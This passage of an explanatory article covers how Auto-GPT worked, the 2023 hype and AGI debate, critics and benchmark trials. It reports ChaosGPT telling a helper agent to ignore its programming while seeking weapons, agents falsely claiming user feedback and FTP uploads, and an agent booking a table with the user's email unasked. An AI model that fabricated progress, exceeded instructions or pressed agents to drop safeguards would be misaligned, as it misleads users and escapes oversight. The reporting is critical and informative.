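# How Auto-GPT was received: the hype, the claims of a step toward AGI, and the criticism

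## What Auto-GPT was and how it worked

Auto-GPT was a free, open-source program designed to make a language model pursue a goal with little human help. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer in Edinburgh, released it on 30 March 2023, sixteen days after OpenAI launched GPT-4. GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a system that has learned to predict text. On its own, an LLM answers a prompt with more text and stops. Auto-GPT surrounded the model with ordinary code, known as scaffolding, that called the model repeatedly, kept a memory for it and gave it tools such as web search. A program like this, in which a model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, is called an agent.

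Auto-GPT became famous far beyond programmers, partly because some people took it for an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or a step toward it. AGI usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do, but writers use the term loosely. Tech Newsday's *Significant Gravitas launches Auto-GPT* (2023) describes AGI as AI that can perform "human-level intellectual tasks". Two days earlier, Kahn's *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023) had described it as the "all-powerful A.I." of science fiction. People who called Auto-GPT a step toward AGI might have meant either.

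### Richards and the release

According to AI Engineer's conference biography, *Toran Bruce Richards*, Richards graduated in game development from Edinburgh Napier University in 2020 and made a gravity simulator and a virtual-reality game. He then ran a company, Significant Gravitas, that applied simulation techniques from video games to other fields. Its clients included ecological organisations and defence contractors.

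Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT*, in an encyclopedia of internet culture, dates the project's first version to 16 March, shortly before its release, under the name EntrepreneurGPT. An early script gave GPT-4 one fixed purpose, to run businesses and increase its own net worth, and the script's tools were placeholders. When the model chose a Google search, the code printed a line announcing the search and returned that line to the model as the result, without running a search. On 30 March Richards tweeted a demonstration of a newer version. He wrote that users could now "give the AI whatever task you like" and pointed them to the code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software.

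### One cycle of the program

Details changed from week to week. What follows fits the program as it stood in April 2023, at about version 0.2.2.

At startup, Auto-GPT asked the user for a name for the AI, a role and up to five goals. Anyone who pressed Enter at every question got Entrepreneur-GPT, whose goals were to increase net worth, grow a Twitter account and manage several businesses. A coding error cut this default role off mid-sentence. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023), a blog post that reproduces the text the program sent, shows the role as an AI designed "to autonomously develop and run businesses with the".

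The code then wrapped the user's entries in a long, fixed prompt containing a few constraints, a numbered list of some twenty commands, a list of resources and some advice on performance ("Every command has a cost, so be smart and efficient"). The commands included searching Google, opening a web page with a question about it, reading, writing and deleting files, running Python code, posting a tweet, starting further GPT agents to take on subtasks, doing nothing, and declaring the task complete. Below the fixed prompt, the code added the date and time, some entries from memory, and as many recent messages as would fit. The last line instructed the model to determine the next command. The developers put this instruction last because the material in between could distract the model from it.

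The model's reply always contained Thoughts, Reasoning, a Plan, Criticism, a sentence for the program to speak aloud, and one command with its details. *Decoding Auto-GPT*, a step-by-step guide, traces this format to ReAct, a prompting method that combines written reasoning with actions. The documentation of LangChain, an open-source toolkit with its own re-implementation of Auto-GPT, shows a typical reply when the goal was to write a weather report for San Francisco. Under Thoughts, the model wrote that it should use a search engine, and under Reasoning, that it had no current weather information in its short-term memory. Its Plan was to search and then write the report, and its Criticism was a reminder to make sure the information was accurate and up to date.

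*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) defines an Auto-GPT-style agent by five properties. The agent gets only high-level goals at the start, generates an internal monologue, can use a tool after a short description and a few examples, keeps a searchable long-term memory, and needs little adapting to a new kind of task.

Ordinary code handled the model's reply. It extracted the command, showed it to the user, ran it, and wrote a line of text giving the command and its result. It saved that line to memory, added it to the message history and called the model again. Chen read the code in an afternoon and, in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, an essay for the venture capital firm Sequoia, described the program as "a light prompting layer running on a recursive loop", with a lasting memory and the ability to write and run code.

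The description "GPT-4 in a loop" fits the early Auto-GPT script, which sent every call to GPT-4, but not the default setup of the April version. By then the settings listed a "fast" model, the older and cheaper GPT-3.5, and a "smart" one, GPT-4, and the main loop ran on the fast model by default. A book published by Packt describes the same split, with GPT-4 used for jobs such as writing code. Users could switch everything to GPT-4, or to GPT-3.5 if they had no access to the newer model. Two people who tried Auto-GPT in the same week may therefore have had different models choosing the steps.

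### Three cycles of a small task

Suppose that a user wants to compare three headphones, A, B and C, on price and battery life, and to save the comparison as a file. The run might go like this:

| Cycle | Command the model writes | What the code does | What goes back to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search Google for "headphones A B C comparison" | Runs the search | A list of links |
| 2 | Open the second link, with the question "What are the price and battery life of A, B and C?" | Fetches the page and has a model summarise it with the question in view | A summary with figures for A and B, and only a price for C |
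| 3 | Write the file headphones.txt, followed by the full text of the report | Saves the text to disk | A message that the file is there |

The model made every important choice here: the search terms, the link, the question and the wording of the report. The code fetched text, saved it and passed it along.

Cycle 3 could have gone differently because the battery life of C was missing. The model might have opened another page to look for it, written the report with a gap, or filled the gap with a plausible number. The code would have saved whatever report the model wrote and sent back the same message, because it could not compare the report with the web page. The model also judged whether the work was finished. In a fourth cycle, it would probably choose the command that declares the task complete, and the program would shut down.

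Commands could also refer to things that did not exist. In a run that Chen published, where the goal was a daughter's birthday party, the model issued a command to read a file of the daughter's preferences, but no such file existed. The code could then only send the model an error message and prompt it for another command.

### The context window and the external memory

An LLM keeps nothing from one call to the next. Whatever it is to take into account has to be in the prompt, and the prompt has to fit the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can handle in one call. Programmers measure this text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Auto-GPT's settings allowed 4,000 tokens for the fast model and 8,000 for the smart one. The lower figure comes to some 3,000 words for prompt and reply together. (The standing prompt gave the model's short-term memory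 as about 4,000 words, a third too many.)

Auto-GPT reserved 1,000 of the 4,000 tokens for the model's reply, which left 3,000 for the input. The standing prompt, the date and the recalled memories could take up to 2,500 of those. Auto-GPT then added recent messages, newest first, until the space ran out, and left out the older ones. When memories filled their share, fewer than 500 tokens, or about 375 words, remained for the record of what the agent had just done.

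The developers used an external memory to get around this limit. After each cycle, the code stored the model's reply, the result and any comment from the user as one entry, along with an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. Before the next call, it looked up the ten entries closest to the last nine messages and put them in the prompt under the words "This reminds you of these events from your past". The store could grow as large as the user liked, but the prompt included only the entries that the search returned. Because the search selected entries by similarity of meaning, it could miss an important early decision if its wording had little to do with the current step.

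Auto-GPT's April code called OpenAI's service directly, without LangChain. Pinecone, a commercial database for embeddings, was optional, and an early copy of the *Auto-GPT* README, the instructions that come with the software, already lists a file on the user's own computer as the default store. Kahn's description of programs like Auto-GPT as linking GPT-4 to LangChain and Pinecone is therefore not quite right for Auto-GPT itself. The program's "long-term memory" was also shorter-lived than the phrase suggests. According to the version 0.2.2 README of Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the program wiped its memory at every start unless the user had set up the Redis database and changed a setting to prevent the wipe. Files did survive from run to run, and the standing prompt included an instruction to save important information to them immediately.

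### Approval, continuous mode and the bill

By default, Auto-GPT stopped before every command for the user's approval. The user could type "y" to approve the command, "y" with a number to approve that many commands in a row, or "n" to quit. Any other text was treated as feedback and sent to the model in place of a result, and the command did not run. But the standing prompt included the constraint "No user assistance", so a model that followed its instructions would not stop to ask the user what they had meant.

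Users could turn on continuous mode, which let Auto-GPT act without pausing for approval until it declared the task complete, it reached the user's limit on the number of cycles, or the user interrupted it from the keyboard. The developers recommended against using this mode. In the README, they called it "potentially dangerous" and warned that the AI might "run forever" or do things the user would not normally allow. For tasks with high security needs, they advised running Auto-GPT on a virtual machine, a simulated computer closed off from the real one.

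Auto-GPT was free, but users had to pay for its calls to OpenAI's models. It reached the models through an API, an interface that lets one program send text to another and get an answer, and it did not work without a paid account. OpenAI charged by the token for both input and output. GPT-4 cost at least 3 cents per 1,000 input tokens and 6 cents per 1,000 output tokens. At those rates, a cycle with 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens cost 12 cents, and fifty such cycles cost $6. GPT-3.5 was much cheaper.

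Most of that input was repetition. Because the model retained nothing between calls, the code resent the standing prompt in every cycle, and the user paid for it each time. Summarizing web pages required additional calls, which the user also paid for. Significant Gravitas told users to set spending limits with OpenAI. These limits mattered most in continuous mode, where nobody was monitoring the run to notice if it stopped making progress.

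### BabyAGI

Much of the coverage treated Auto-GPT together with BabyAGI, a program by Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the venture capital firm Untapped Capital. Nakajima shared the original on Twitter on 28 March, two days before Auto-GPT's release, then published a version cut to 105 lines of code. BabyAGI worked through a to-do list. It took the first task, had the model answer it, stored the answer, had the model write new tasks based on it, reordered the list and started again. Nakajima told Fast Company Middle East that he had modelled the program on his own working day, in which he starts on the first item in the morning, adds tasks as they come up and reorders the list at night.

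The two programs differed most in what they could do beyond exchanging text with the model. Auto-GPT could search the web, change files and run code. The original BabyAGI produced only text and, as Kahn noted, did not carry out what the model proposed, although other developers soon built versions that did. A friend of Nakajima's came up with the name BabyAGI after seeing the post, and it was not meant as a technical claim. Kahn used "AutoGPT" for a whole category of software and counted BabyAGI as one popular version of it, so a statement about "AutoGPTs" from that April may be based on either program.

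## What the press and social media claimed in spring 2023

Writers usually cited GitHub stars to show how popular Auto-GPT had become. A star is a bookmark that a GitHub user gives a software project, and the count is public. *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023), a sceptical post for the software company Jina AI, reported on 13 April that Auto-GPT had gathered 44,000 stars in seven days. The program had been out for fourteen days by then, so either most of the stars came in the second week or the figure was already old. VentureBeat reported 82,000 around 17 April, more than PyTorch, the open-source toolkit that many researchers use to build neural networks. According to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*, the count passed 100,000 on 21 April. Chen noted that Auto-GPT had overtaken even Python, the language its developers wrote it in. If Xiao's figure was current on 13 April, the project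 gained about 9,500 stars a day over the next four days and about half as many, 4,500 a day, over the four after that.

Anyone with a GitHub account can give a star with one click. The star counts are good evidence that a great many programmers had heard of Auto-GPT and wanted to find it again, and the dates show how fast the news spread. They don't show how many people installed the program or completed a task with it. The comparison with PyTorch is especially misleading, since people who use a tool every day have little reason to bookmark it. VentureBeat also reported figures for AgentGPT, a similar browser-based agent. Nine days after its launch, it had 14,000 stars and more than 280,000 users, or about twenty users per star. There was no matching user count for Auto-GPT, which ran on people's own computers. Sequoia, which invests in AI companies, called the traction of such agents "undeniable"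 but immediately added that their usefulness for real tasks was unclear.

### Businesses that would run themselves

Many of the boldest claims were about money. Before Auto-GPT, people were already asking ChatGPT to act as a startup co-founder and supply the business idea, the plan and the marketing copy, a trend known as HustleGPT. Kahn reports that Nakajima built the BabyAGI prototype to automate the whole process, with GPT-4 running a company by itself. He concluded only after sharing it that it worked better as an agent for tasks than as a founder.

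The idea of the automatic company persisted after that conclusion. Kahn wrote that BabyAGI could "create and run a content marketing business", and VentureBeat repeated the example about two days later in nearly the same words. Neither article named a business that an agent was running. The closest example was Kahn's mention of videos in which people used BabyAGI to look for sales prospects. VentureBeat also reported the complaint that "hustle bros", people promoting get-rich schemes, were behind the excitement. Its reporter conceded that this might be true but thought the pace of development was real.

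Other posts were vaguer. Christian, who blogs about learning and technology, collected several from 11 and 12 April. One writer called Auto-GPT "the next BIG thing in AI" and another compared it to giving GPT models "a memory and a body". Digital Trends' *What is Auto-GPT?* had a headline about agents "taking over the internet". Jay Scambler, a consultant who builds AI tools for small businesses, told VentureBeat that anyone could now manage a tireless team of agents that executed code almost flawlessly, "depending on who you ask". Nicola Bianzino, chief technology officer of the accounting firm EY, found Auto-GPT fascinating but said he did not yet understand in detail how it worked.

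Successful demonstrations spread more widely than the failures behind them. On 9 April Sully Omar, a developer in Vancouver, posted admiringly about an agent that had researched waterproof shoes for an imaginary shoe company and had considered whether the reviews were fake. Lifehacker repeated the story as an example of what people were doing with Auto-GPT. In Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*, however, Omar said that agents "get confused" and that during his shoe research the model had gone off topic and studied shoelaces.

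The most repeated endorsement came from Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI researcher who had earlier directed AI at Tesla. He called AutoGPTs the "next frontier of prompt engineering". Prompt engineering means wording a model's input to improve its output, so his remark was about getting more out of existing models, a much narrower claim than one about general intelligence. In the same thread he listed reasons for caution, which Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an enthusiastic essay for software engineers, quotes near its end. He wrote that GPT models are unaware of their own strengths and limits, including their finite context window and poor mental arithmetic, and that an unlucky sample can send them "off the rails". A model's word choice is partly random, and in a loop a bad choice becomes part of the text the model continues from. In a talk that May, Karpathy described Auto-GPT as overhyped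 and not yet fit for practical use, though worth watching for ideas.

### ChaosGPT

In early April a user told Auto-GPT to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. The user switched on continuous mode, named the agent ChaosGPT and posted a video of the run, which Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) describes. ChaosGPT first searched Google for the most destructive weapons. It picked out the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961, from a news article and wrote that it should tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such things. It then started a helper agent, running on GPT-3.5, to research weapons further. The helper replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT prompted it to ignore its programming, without success, and then went back to searching Google.

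When Vice published its article, ChaosGPT's only effect on the outside world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers. The video got more than 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme, so nearly everyone who heard of ChaosGPT heard of it from the video or the press.

Journalists covered these events very differently. On 11 April BGR ran *AI Bot Tweets Out Plan To 'Eliminate' Humanity*, which described the bot as trying to form an alliance of AIs against humanity. The bot had used Auto-GPT's ordinary command for starting a helper. BGR also attributed Auto-GPT to OpenAI, which had supplied only the model. Futurism concluded that ChaosGPT had produced only a "combative Twitter account". Vice's reporter found the video funny and thought it mattered mainly because it showed what publicly available models could do.

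The ChaosGPT stunt gave reporters a villain to write about and tied a program for market research to the argument over human extinction. Chen thought that the popularity of agents had probably done more to spread fear of AI doom than to bring superintelligence closer. A commenter in the forum discussion *“GPT agents” are cool experiments, but the demos look sort of fake?* compared the public to the cinema audience that reportedly fled from a film of an approaching train in 1895. ChaosGPT wrote the way a world-destroying agent might write, and viewers mistook the style for ability. The commenter added that the comparison was imperfect, because a filmed train can never hurt anyone, while the mechanism behind ChaosGPT was harmless only for the time being.

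The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* made a similar argument. ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to use a weapon, but it was an example of what the newsletter called the "unilateralist's curse", the idea that once somebody builds an AI that can do severe harm, one person asking for that harm is enough to cause it. The episode is fair evidence that someone will ask, because Auto-GPT had been public for about a week when someone gave it the worst instruction they could think of.

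### The argument that loops lead to AGI

Most people who made the proto-AGI claim, that Auto-GPT was an early form of AGI or a direct step toward it, did so in a sentence and gave no argument. Assembled from what its supporters wrote, the reasoning runs like this:

1. GPT-4 can already reason about almost any subject.
2. Compared with a person, it lacks goals, a lasting memory and the ability to act.
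3. A loop with storage and tools supplies all of these.
4. Better loops will therefore lead toward AGI.

One reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter wrote that GPT-4 was limited by its access to information and its long-term memory, and that Auto-GPT eased both limits. The reader thought a full AGI would probably follow once developers had learned to prune useless actions and costs had come down. Latent Space gave a more careful version of this argument, describing how researchers had added one ability after another to language models: step-by-step reasoning, external memory, control of a web browser, the use of tools and, with the new agents, planning.

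The list of what GPT-4 lacked should also include planning. Latent Space itself points out that *Sparks of AGI*, a paper in which Microsoft researchers made the case for GPT-4's general abilities, singled out planning as a notable weakness. A loop can prompt the model for a plan at every step, but the model still has to produce the plan. Latent Space therefore expected that models would have to improve before agents could plan reliably. This is a large concession from an essay that hailed agents as the next "killer app", because it means that much of the hoped-for progress would have to come from the model rather than the loop.

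Auto-GPT's memory was patchy and by default was lost on restart. Sequoia observed that such agents learned nothing from earlier attempts and not much from their mistakes. Errors also had more chances to accumulate because Auto-GPT ran in a loop. Daniel Jeffries, a former chief information officer of Stability AI, told VentureBeat that its reasoning failed 15 to 30% of the time, but he cited no measurement. If his figure applied to each step independently, a ten-step run would finish without an error about 20% of the time at a 15% failure rate and about 3% of the time at a 30% rate.

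Whether Auto-GPT was a step toward AGI also depends largely on the definition of AGI. Fast Company Middle East wrote that agents suggested "an important step toward artificial general intelligence", and explained AGI as systems smart enough to work on their own without human involvement. That definition is mostly about autonomy, so any program that needs less supervision counts as progress toward AGI. TheTechOasis, a newsletter, reported that "hypers or doomsayers" were calling Auto-GPT the obvious next step for AGI. It agreed only in part, arguing that an AGI would be autonomous but that many autonomous machines, such as industrial robots, have no mind. The newsletter was discussing sentience, which is a separate question, but autonomy does not imply intelligence either.

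### The program and its direction

Hardly any of the journalists thought Auto-GPT was already AGI. Kahn wrote in Fortune that BabyAGI was "definitely not AGI" and said the same of AutoGPTs in general. Fast Company Middle East agreed that BabyAGI was not generally intelligent, but thought it was important because its architecture might push language models toward something like AGI.

Jim Fan, an AI scientist at the chip maker Nvidia, considered Auto-GPT only "a fun experiment" and warned that most of the impressive demonstrations were "heavily cherry-picked". Aleksa Gordić, a former DeepMind researcher, likewise found the development exciting but overhyped, according to Analytics India Magazine. Auto-GPT's developers were also cautious. According to Lifehacker, they described it on their project page as an experiment that might perform poorly in complex business settings, and asked anyone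 who found otherwise to share their results.

Enthusiasts replied that the programs were very young. Omar pointed out to Fast Company Middle East that only nine days had passed, and he expected developers to find guardrails that would keep an agent on its task. A selected demonstration shows that the program managed something once, and what works occasionally with one model may work routinely with a better one. But it doesn't show how often the program failed or whether more scaffolding would fix the failures. Fan's criticism therefore discredits most of the evidence for Auto-GPT's abilities in April 2023 but leaves open whether the approach was promising.

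The writer Sarah Constantin took up that question in an essay the same month, *Why I Am Not an AI Doomer*. She accepted that a powerful AGI with its own goals would threaten human existence and that building one was physically possible. But she did not expect one in the 2020s, and probably not in the 2030s, because nobody knew how to build a machine that pursued goals coherently and persistently. She considered agents like Auto-GPT at best a weak approximation of such a machine.

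Constantin argued that an agent needs to understand causes to pursue a goal, because it has to work out what would happen if it did one thing and not another. Knowing which things occur together is not enough. For example, a barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down does not bring rain. She doubted that training on text would give a model this kind of knowledge. She also argued that a real agent must keep its goal when its way of describing the world changes, which she called robustness across ontologies. A chess engine trained on one format for recording the board generally cannot transfer its skill to another, but a person who wants to win at chess has the same goal on a wooden board and on a screen.

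Mowshowitz admired Constantin's essay but was not persuaded. He could not see how a model of the world could work without including causes, so he expected causal understanding to emerge as models improved, even if no one aimed for it. He conceded more on stable goals, calling Auto-GPT's lack of them a "key and perhaps fatal weakness", but he thought years of tinkering by the whole internet would produce scaffolding that kept goals stable about as well as humans do. He was most confident in rejecting Constantin's argument that the financial incentive to solve these problems was weak, because he thought real agents were so valuable that people were bound to keep trying. On causes and goals, both were predicting, and neither could point to an experiment that settled the matter.

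Constantin later moved somewhat closer to his view. In *Rethinking AI*, a follow-up from around mid-2024, she wrote that she no longer stood by the essay in its original form. She had "seriously underrated the AI industry" and its willingness to pay for difficult research, and she now expected it to create fully intelligent minds sooner or later. She still thought there was something special about agency and that no current model had agency.

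Agents became a lasting part of the field. In February 2026, Karpathy called them "a new layer on top of LLMs" in a post that Willison (2026) quoted. The following month, Fortune (2026) described an agent of his that adjusts the training code of a smaller AI model. But these agents run on far stronger models than GPT-4, so their success does not show that better loops alone would have been enough.

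### Weak agents now or strong agents later

Mowshowitz defended the direction but was scathing about the program. He wrote that Auto-GPT had so far accomplished "absolutely nothing", then allowed that this was not quite fair. Some people reported that it did market research faster than they could with GPT-4 or Bing. The other good reports were about things those tools could more or less do already, though the agent needed less prodding from the user. He was also struck by how few people were showing off results. This is some evidence that Auto-GPT had achieved little, since the same circles were posting eagerly about its potential, and finished work would have made a better post than a prediction. It is weaker evidence than a test would be, because he was writing within weeks of the release, when by his own account most people were still setting up their tools.

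He nevertheless welcomed the agents on safety grounds. Auto-GPT had shown that people would wrap any available model in code that turned it into an agent, so AI could not be kept safe for long by building only models that answer questions and never pursue goals. Since people would do this anyway, Mowshowitz argued, it was better that they start with weak models. Otherwise there would be an "agent overhang," in which models grew very capable while nobody was using them as agents, until someone added a loop and suddenly released a powerful agent. If weak agents were already in use, capability would rise gradually, and accidents would serve as warnings while there was still time to correct course.

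The argument also depends on people responding to the alarms, and on the failures of weak agents resembling those of strong ones closely enough to teach something. ChaosGPT is an awkward case for the argument because it gave a clear warning about what users would ask for, and much of its audience laughed. Another drawback is that whoever builds a strong agent can use every improvement made to the scaffolding of a weak one. Mowshowitz would presumably answer that the improvements were coming regardless, which is where his argument started. He also called for experiments at every stage to find out how much damage an agent could do.

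The Center for AI Safety agreed that agents like Auto-GPT were in their infancy and repeated their own mistakes, but regarded them as a step toward the dangerous deployment of autonomous AI because they reduced human oversight. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that language models were "quite limited" but that agents built on them were potentially much more powerful, and that he could easily imagine situations in which they would be hard to control. He saw agents as a step toward systems that could act by themselves across the internet, and thought their development deserved careful assessment. For the moment, he was most concerned that an agent would accidentally run up a large bill with OpenAI.

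## Trials, costs and benchmark results

Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware, a computer hardware review site, tried Auto-GPT and BabyAGI over a couple of weeks in April 2023. He never got the large bill that worried Etzioni, since he estimated that a request might cost only a fraction of a penny. But he could not find any practical job that either program did well.

### A website, a tutorial and a restaurant

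In his most successful run, Piltch asked Auto-GPT to build a website for an invented web design company, Geek-in-Chief Designs. He requested a home page, a contact page and a privacy policy saying that the company did not collect or sell any user data, and told Auto-GPT to stop when it had saved the files. After about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, it had produced the three pages, with a mediocre design and mostly invented text. It added a "team of experienced developers" to the home page, though Piltch had never mentioned one. Under Criticism, it had written that the privacy policy must be "absolutely accurate", but it wrote in the policy that the company might "collect, store, and use several types of personal information", including names and addresses.

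Piltch conceded that he had supplied too little detail and that a human designer would have asked questions. The lack of detail explains the imaginary developers but not the privacy policy, for which he had supplied the one fact that mattered. He also complained that a user could not intervene until the whole list of tasks was finished. That overstates the problem, because the approval prompt accepted typed feedback at every step, though the user had to spot the mistake first.

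In another session, Piltch asked for a tutorial on customising the Windows 11 Start menu. After producing a first draft, the model wrote that it would need to "test it out on a sample group of users and gather feedback". Piltch wondered where it would find them, but approved the step. About ten seconds later, the model wrote that it had refined the tutorial "based on the feedback received". The tutorial had barely changed. It still placed the Start button in the bottom-left corner, although Windows 11 centres it by default, and confused the Start menu with another company's program.

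Clayton O'Dell, a computer science student, was more impressed. In *Why I Fired My AI Agent*, published in The New Atlantis, O'Dell describes asking Auto-GPT for a highly rated restaurant in Lyon with a table for two the following Friday. When Google gave poor results, the agent changed its code, switched to another search engine and tried again. O'Dell says it then booked a table using O'Dell's email address, without being asked to. AgentGPT, given the same request, listed restaurants with free tables and suggested a booking site. O'Dell takes the Lyon booking at face value and mentions no confirmation from the restaurant. Auto-GPT may have exceeded its instructions, or the booking may have been imaginary, like Piltch's test readers.

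Other trials were smaller. Will Knight of WIRED asked Auto-GPT for a public figure's email address and did not get the right one. Sully Omar used it to research waterproof shoes, and the research drifted to shoelaces. His trial may still count as a partial success, because Gizmodo's *Yo dawg, I heard you like AI…* credits him with getting Auto-GPT to complete some simple market research. Gizmodo also mentions users who said they had ordered food or booked flights through a platform built on Auto-GPT, but it found that people mainly used the program for lists and simple research.

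### Loops and hallucinated progress

Omar told Fast Company Middle East that agents could not tell when they were "going in a loop". Piltch had this problem with BabyAGI. When he asked for five Windows tutorials, the program listed five topics and wrote the first tutorial. It then replaced the whole list and began again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier. He had to stop it from the keyboard.

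Auto-GPT could get stuck for a similar reason. Its context window left little room for recent messages, so the record of a failed attempt soon dropped out of the prompt. Unless the memory search retrieved it, the model then received nearly the same text as before the attempt and was likely to choose the same command. Xiao blamed the short list of commands and GPT-4's limited skill at dividing a problem into parts that those commands could handle. If no command fits a subtask, the model has no better option than the one that just failed.

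The imaginary test readers are a case of hallucinated progress, in which an agent's output describes something as done that the agent has not done. Auto-GPT had no command for surveying users. But the model's plan to gather feedback went into the prompt for the next call, and a passage about gathering feedback normally goes on to describe the feedback. The code ran commands but did not check whether the events described in the model's output had happened.

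A false report could then become the basis for later steps. During the website run, the model wrote about uploading the pages to a server by FTP, a standard way of transferring files. Piltch knew of no such function in Auto-GPT and had given it no login details. Its next output nevertheless recommended focusing on "our successes with FTP(S) transfer". A user watching the screen can see a loop, but hallucinated progress looks like success, so someone who reads only the final report may never notice it.

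Nobody counted how often Auto-GPT failed at tasks or got stuck in loops. Chatterjee's *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why* quotes one Reddit user who said Auto-GPT had completed none of the tasks they requested and another who had paid for it to go round in circles. It also mentions loops that lasted all night. Xiao had reported the same thing from tweets, and the two articles share an example about holiday recipes, so they may well rely on the same few complaints.

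### What a run cost

Xiao's estimate of the cost assumes that every step fills GPT-4's 8,000-token context window, with 80% of the tokens going in and 20% coming out:

- 6,400 input tokens at $0.03 per 1,000 cost $0.192.
- 1,600 output tokens at $0.06 per 1,000 cost $0.096.
- One step therefore costs $0.288, and 50 steps cost $14.40.

Xiao offered no data for his estimate that a small task takes 50 steps. The cost per step is close to the maximum for a single call because it assumes a reply of 1,600 tokens, or about 1,200 words, which is long for some brief notes and one command. With 3,000 tokens in and 500 out per step, 50 steps would cost $6.

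Xiao also complained that Auto-GPT could not save a successful series of steps and run it again with one word changed. Someone who had spent $14.40 finding a Christmas recipe would have to spend it again to find one for Thanksgiving. Failed attempts cost money too, so if one attempt in four succeeds and each costs $14.40, a success costs $57.60 on average.

Users reported very different bills. Chatterjee quotes a user of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, who "wasted $10 of API access" but expected the program to be amazing in a year or so. O'Dell ran it for a couple of hours and paid less than 20 cents. The choice of model probably explains most of the gap. At GPT-4's prices, $10 buys about 35 of Xiao's full steps, which a loop could use up in one sitting, while 20 cents buys fewer than 7,000 input tokens, enough for two or three calls. O'Dell believed that the paid account provided GPT-4,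 but a two-hour run at that price must have used GPT-3.5 for nearly everything, as the program's main loop did by default in April. Piltch's figure of a fraction of a penny per request also suggests GPT-3.5, because 3,000 tokens of input alone cost 9 cents with GPT-4.

Some bills were also lower because Auto-GPT cost nothing to run while it waited for the user to approve a step. A two-hour session might therefore include few calls. In continuous mode, which had no such pauses, an agent could make about 360 calls an hour, based on Xiao's figure of roughly ten seconds per GPT-4 call. At $0.288 each, those calls would cost more than $100.

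### How errors compound

If an agent fails at each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At Jeffries' failure rates of 15% and 30%, a ten-step run has only about a 20% and 3% chance of success, respectively. Over Xiao's 50 steps, even a 15% failure rate leaves about one error-free run in 3,400. For half of all 50-step runs to be error-free, the failure rate would have to be about 1.4% per step.

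Jeffries gave his estimate informally and told VentureBeat that "we don't really know what an error looks like". The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one, and neither is quite true. O'Dell's agent recovered from a bad search by changing search engines. Errors also came in clusters, as when the imaginary FTP upload led to a further false claim. For a given average failure rate, clustering leaves more runs without errors, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. The formula therefore probably underestimates how often Auto-GPT would finish a task, but it does explain how a program could make sensible choices at most steps and still seldom finish a long one.

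### Shopping and household games

In June 2023, Yang and colleagues published a controlled test of Auto-GPT-style agents in two simulated environments. WebShop is an imitation online shop with more than a million products copied from Amazon. The agent receives a request, such as a faux-leather folding storage box of a given size and below a given price, and succeeds only if it buys an item that meets every requirement. ALFWorld is a set of text games about household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop.

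The researchers gave Auto-GPT each request as its goal, turned every permitted action into a command, and added one to three examples of how to use the commands. They compared it with programs trained specifically for each environment by imitating demonstrations.

| Agent | WebShop, 50 tasks | ALFWorld, 134 games |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 24.0% | 48.5% |
| Trained program | 22.7% | 30.6% |
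| Auto-GPT with Claude | 14.0% | 8.2% |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-3.5 | 12.0% | 7.5% |
| Auto-GPT with Vicuna, an open model | 0% | 0% |

On WebShop, GPT-4 and the trained program differed by less than one task out of 50, and the researchers ran Auto-GPT only once. The trained program did better on a score that gives partial credit for nearly suitable purchases. It always bought something, while Auto-GPT with GPT-4 bought an item in only 68% of the tasks. When Auto-GPT did buy, it chose correctly more often. The ALFWorld result is much more conclusive. GPT-4 solved 65 games and the trained program solved 41, even though the trained program could take 50 steps and Auto-GPT only 35.

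Yang and colleagues concluded that Auto-GPT had proved its potential for practical use. Their results show that the loop could work, but an agent that fails three shopping requests in four is not yet practical. GPT-4, with no special training for these games, beat a program that had been trained for them. Heating a mug and putting it down takes at least six actions, even for an agent that knows where the mug is. With a 15% chance of a fatal error at each action, the agent would succeed at most 38% of the time. GPT-4's overall success rate in the games was higher, so it either made fewer errors there or recovered from some of them.

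The weaker models' failures resemble Piltch's experience. Yang and colleagues also give a completion rate, apparently the share of games the agent ended before running out of steps. With GPT-3.5, Auto-GPT completed about 116 of the 134 games but solved only 10. In more than a hundred games, it seems to have stopped as if the task were done when it was not.

In another experiment, the researchers showed the models suggestions from the trained program. That program has no language model but can loop just as badly, and in one game it kept going to the same cabinet dozens of times. GPT-4 mostly ignored the bad advice. GPT-3.5 often copied the repetition, and its success rate fell from 7.5% to 3%. Repetition in the prompt can evidently lead a weak model to repeat itself.

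### GAIA, in 2023 and since

Auto-GPT faced a broader test in November 2023, when *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presented 466 questions that are simple for people but tedious to answer, each with one short correct answer. Craig Swift of the AutoGPT company co-wrote the paper. One easy question is how many patients were enrolled in a certain clinical trial on acne, as listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health. Its writer needed eight steps and eight minutes to find the answer, 90. The researchers sorted the questions into three levels, with harder questions requiring more steps and tools.

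People answered 92% correctly overall. The paper's appendix gives the scores by level:

| Who or what answered | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 |

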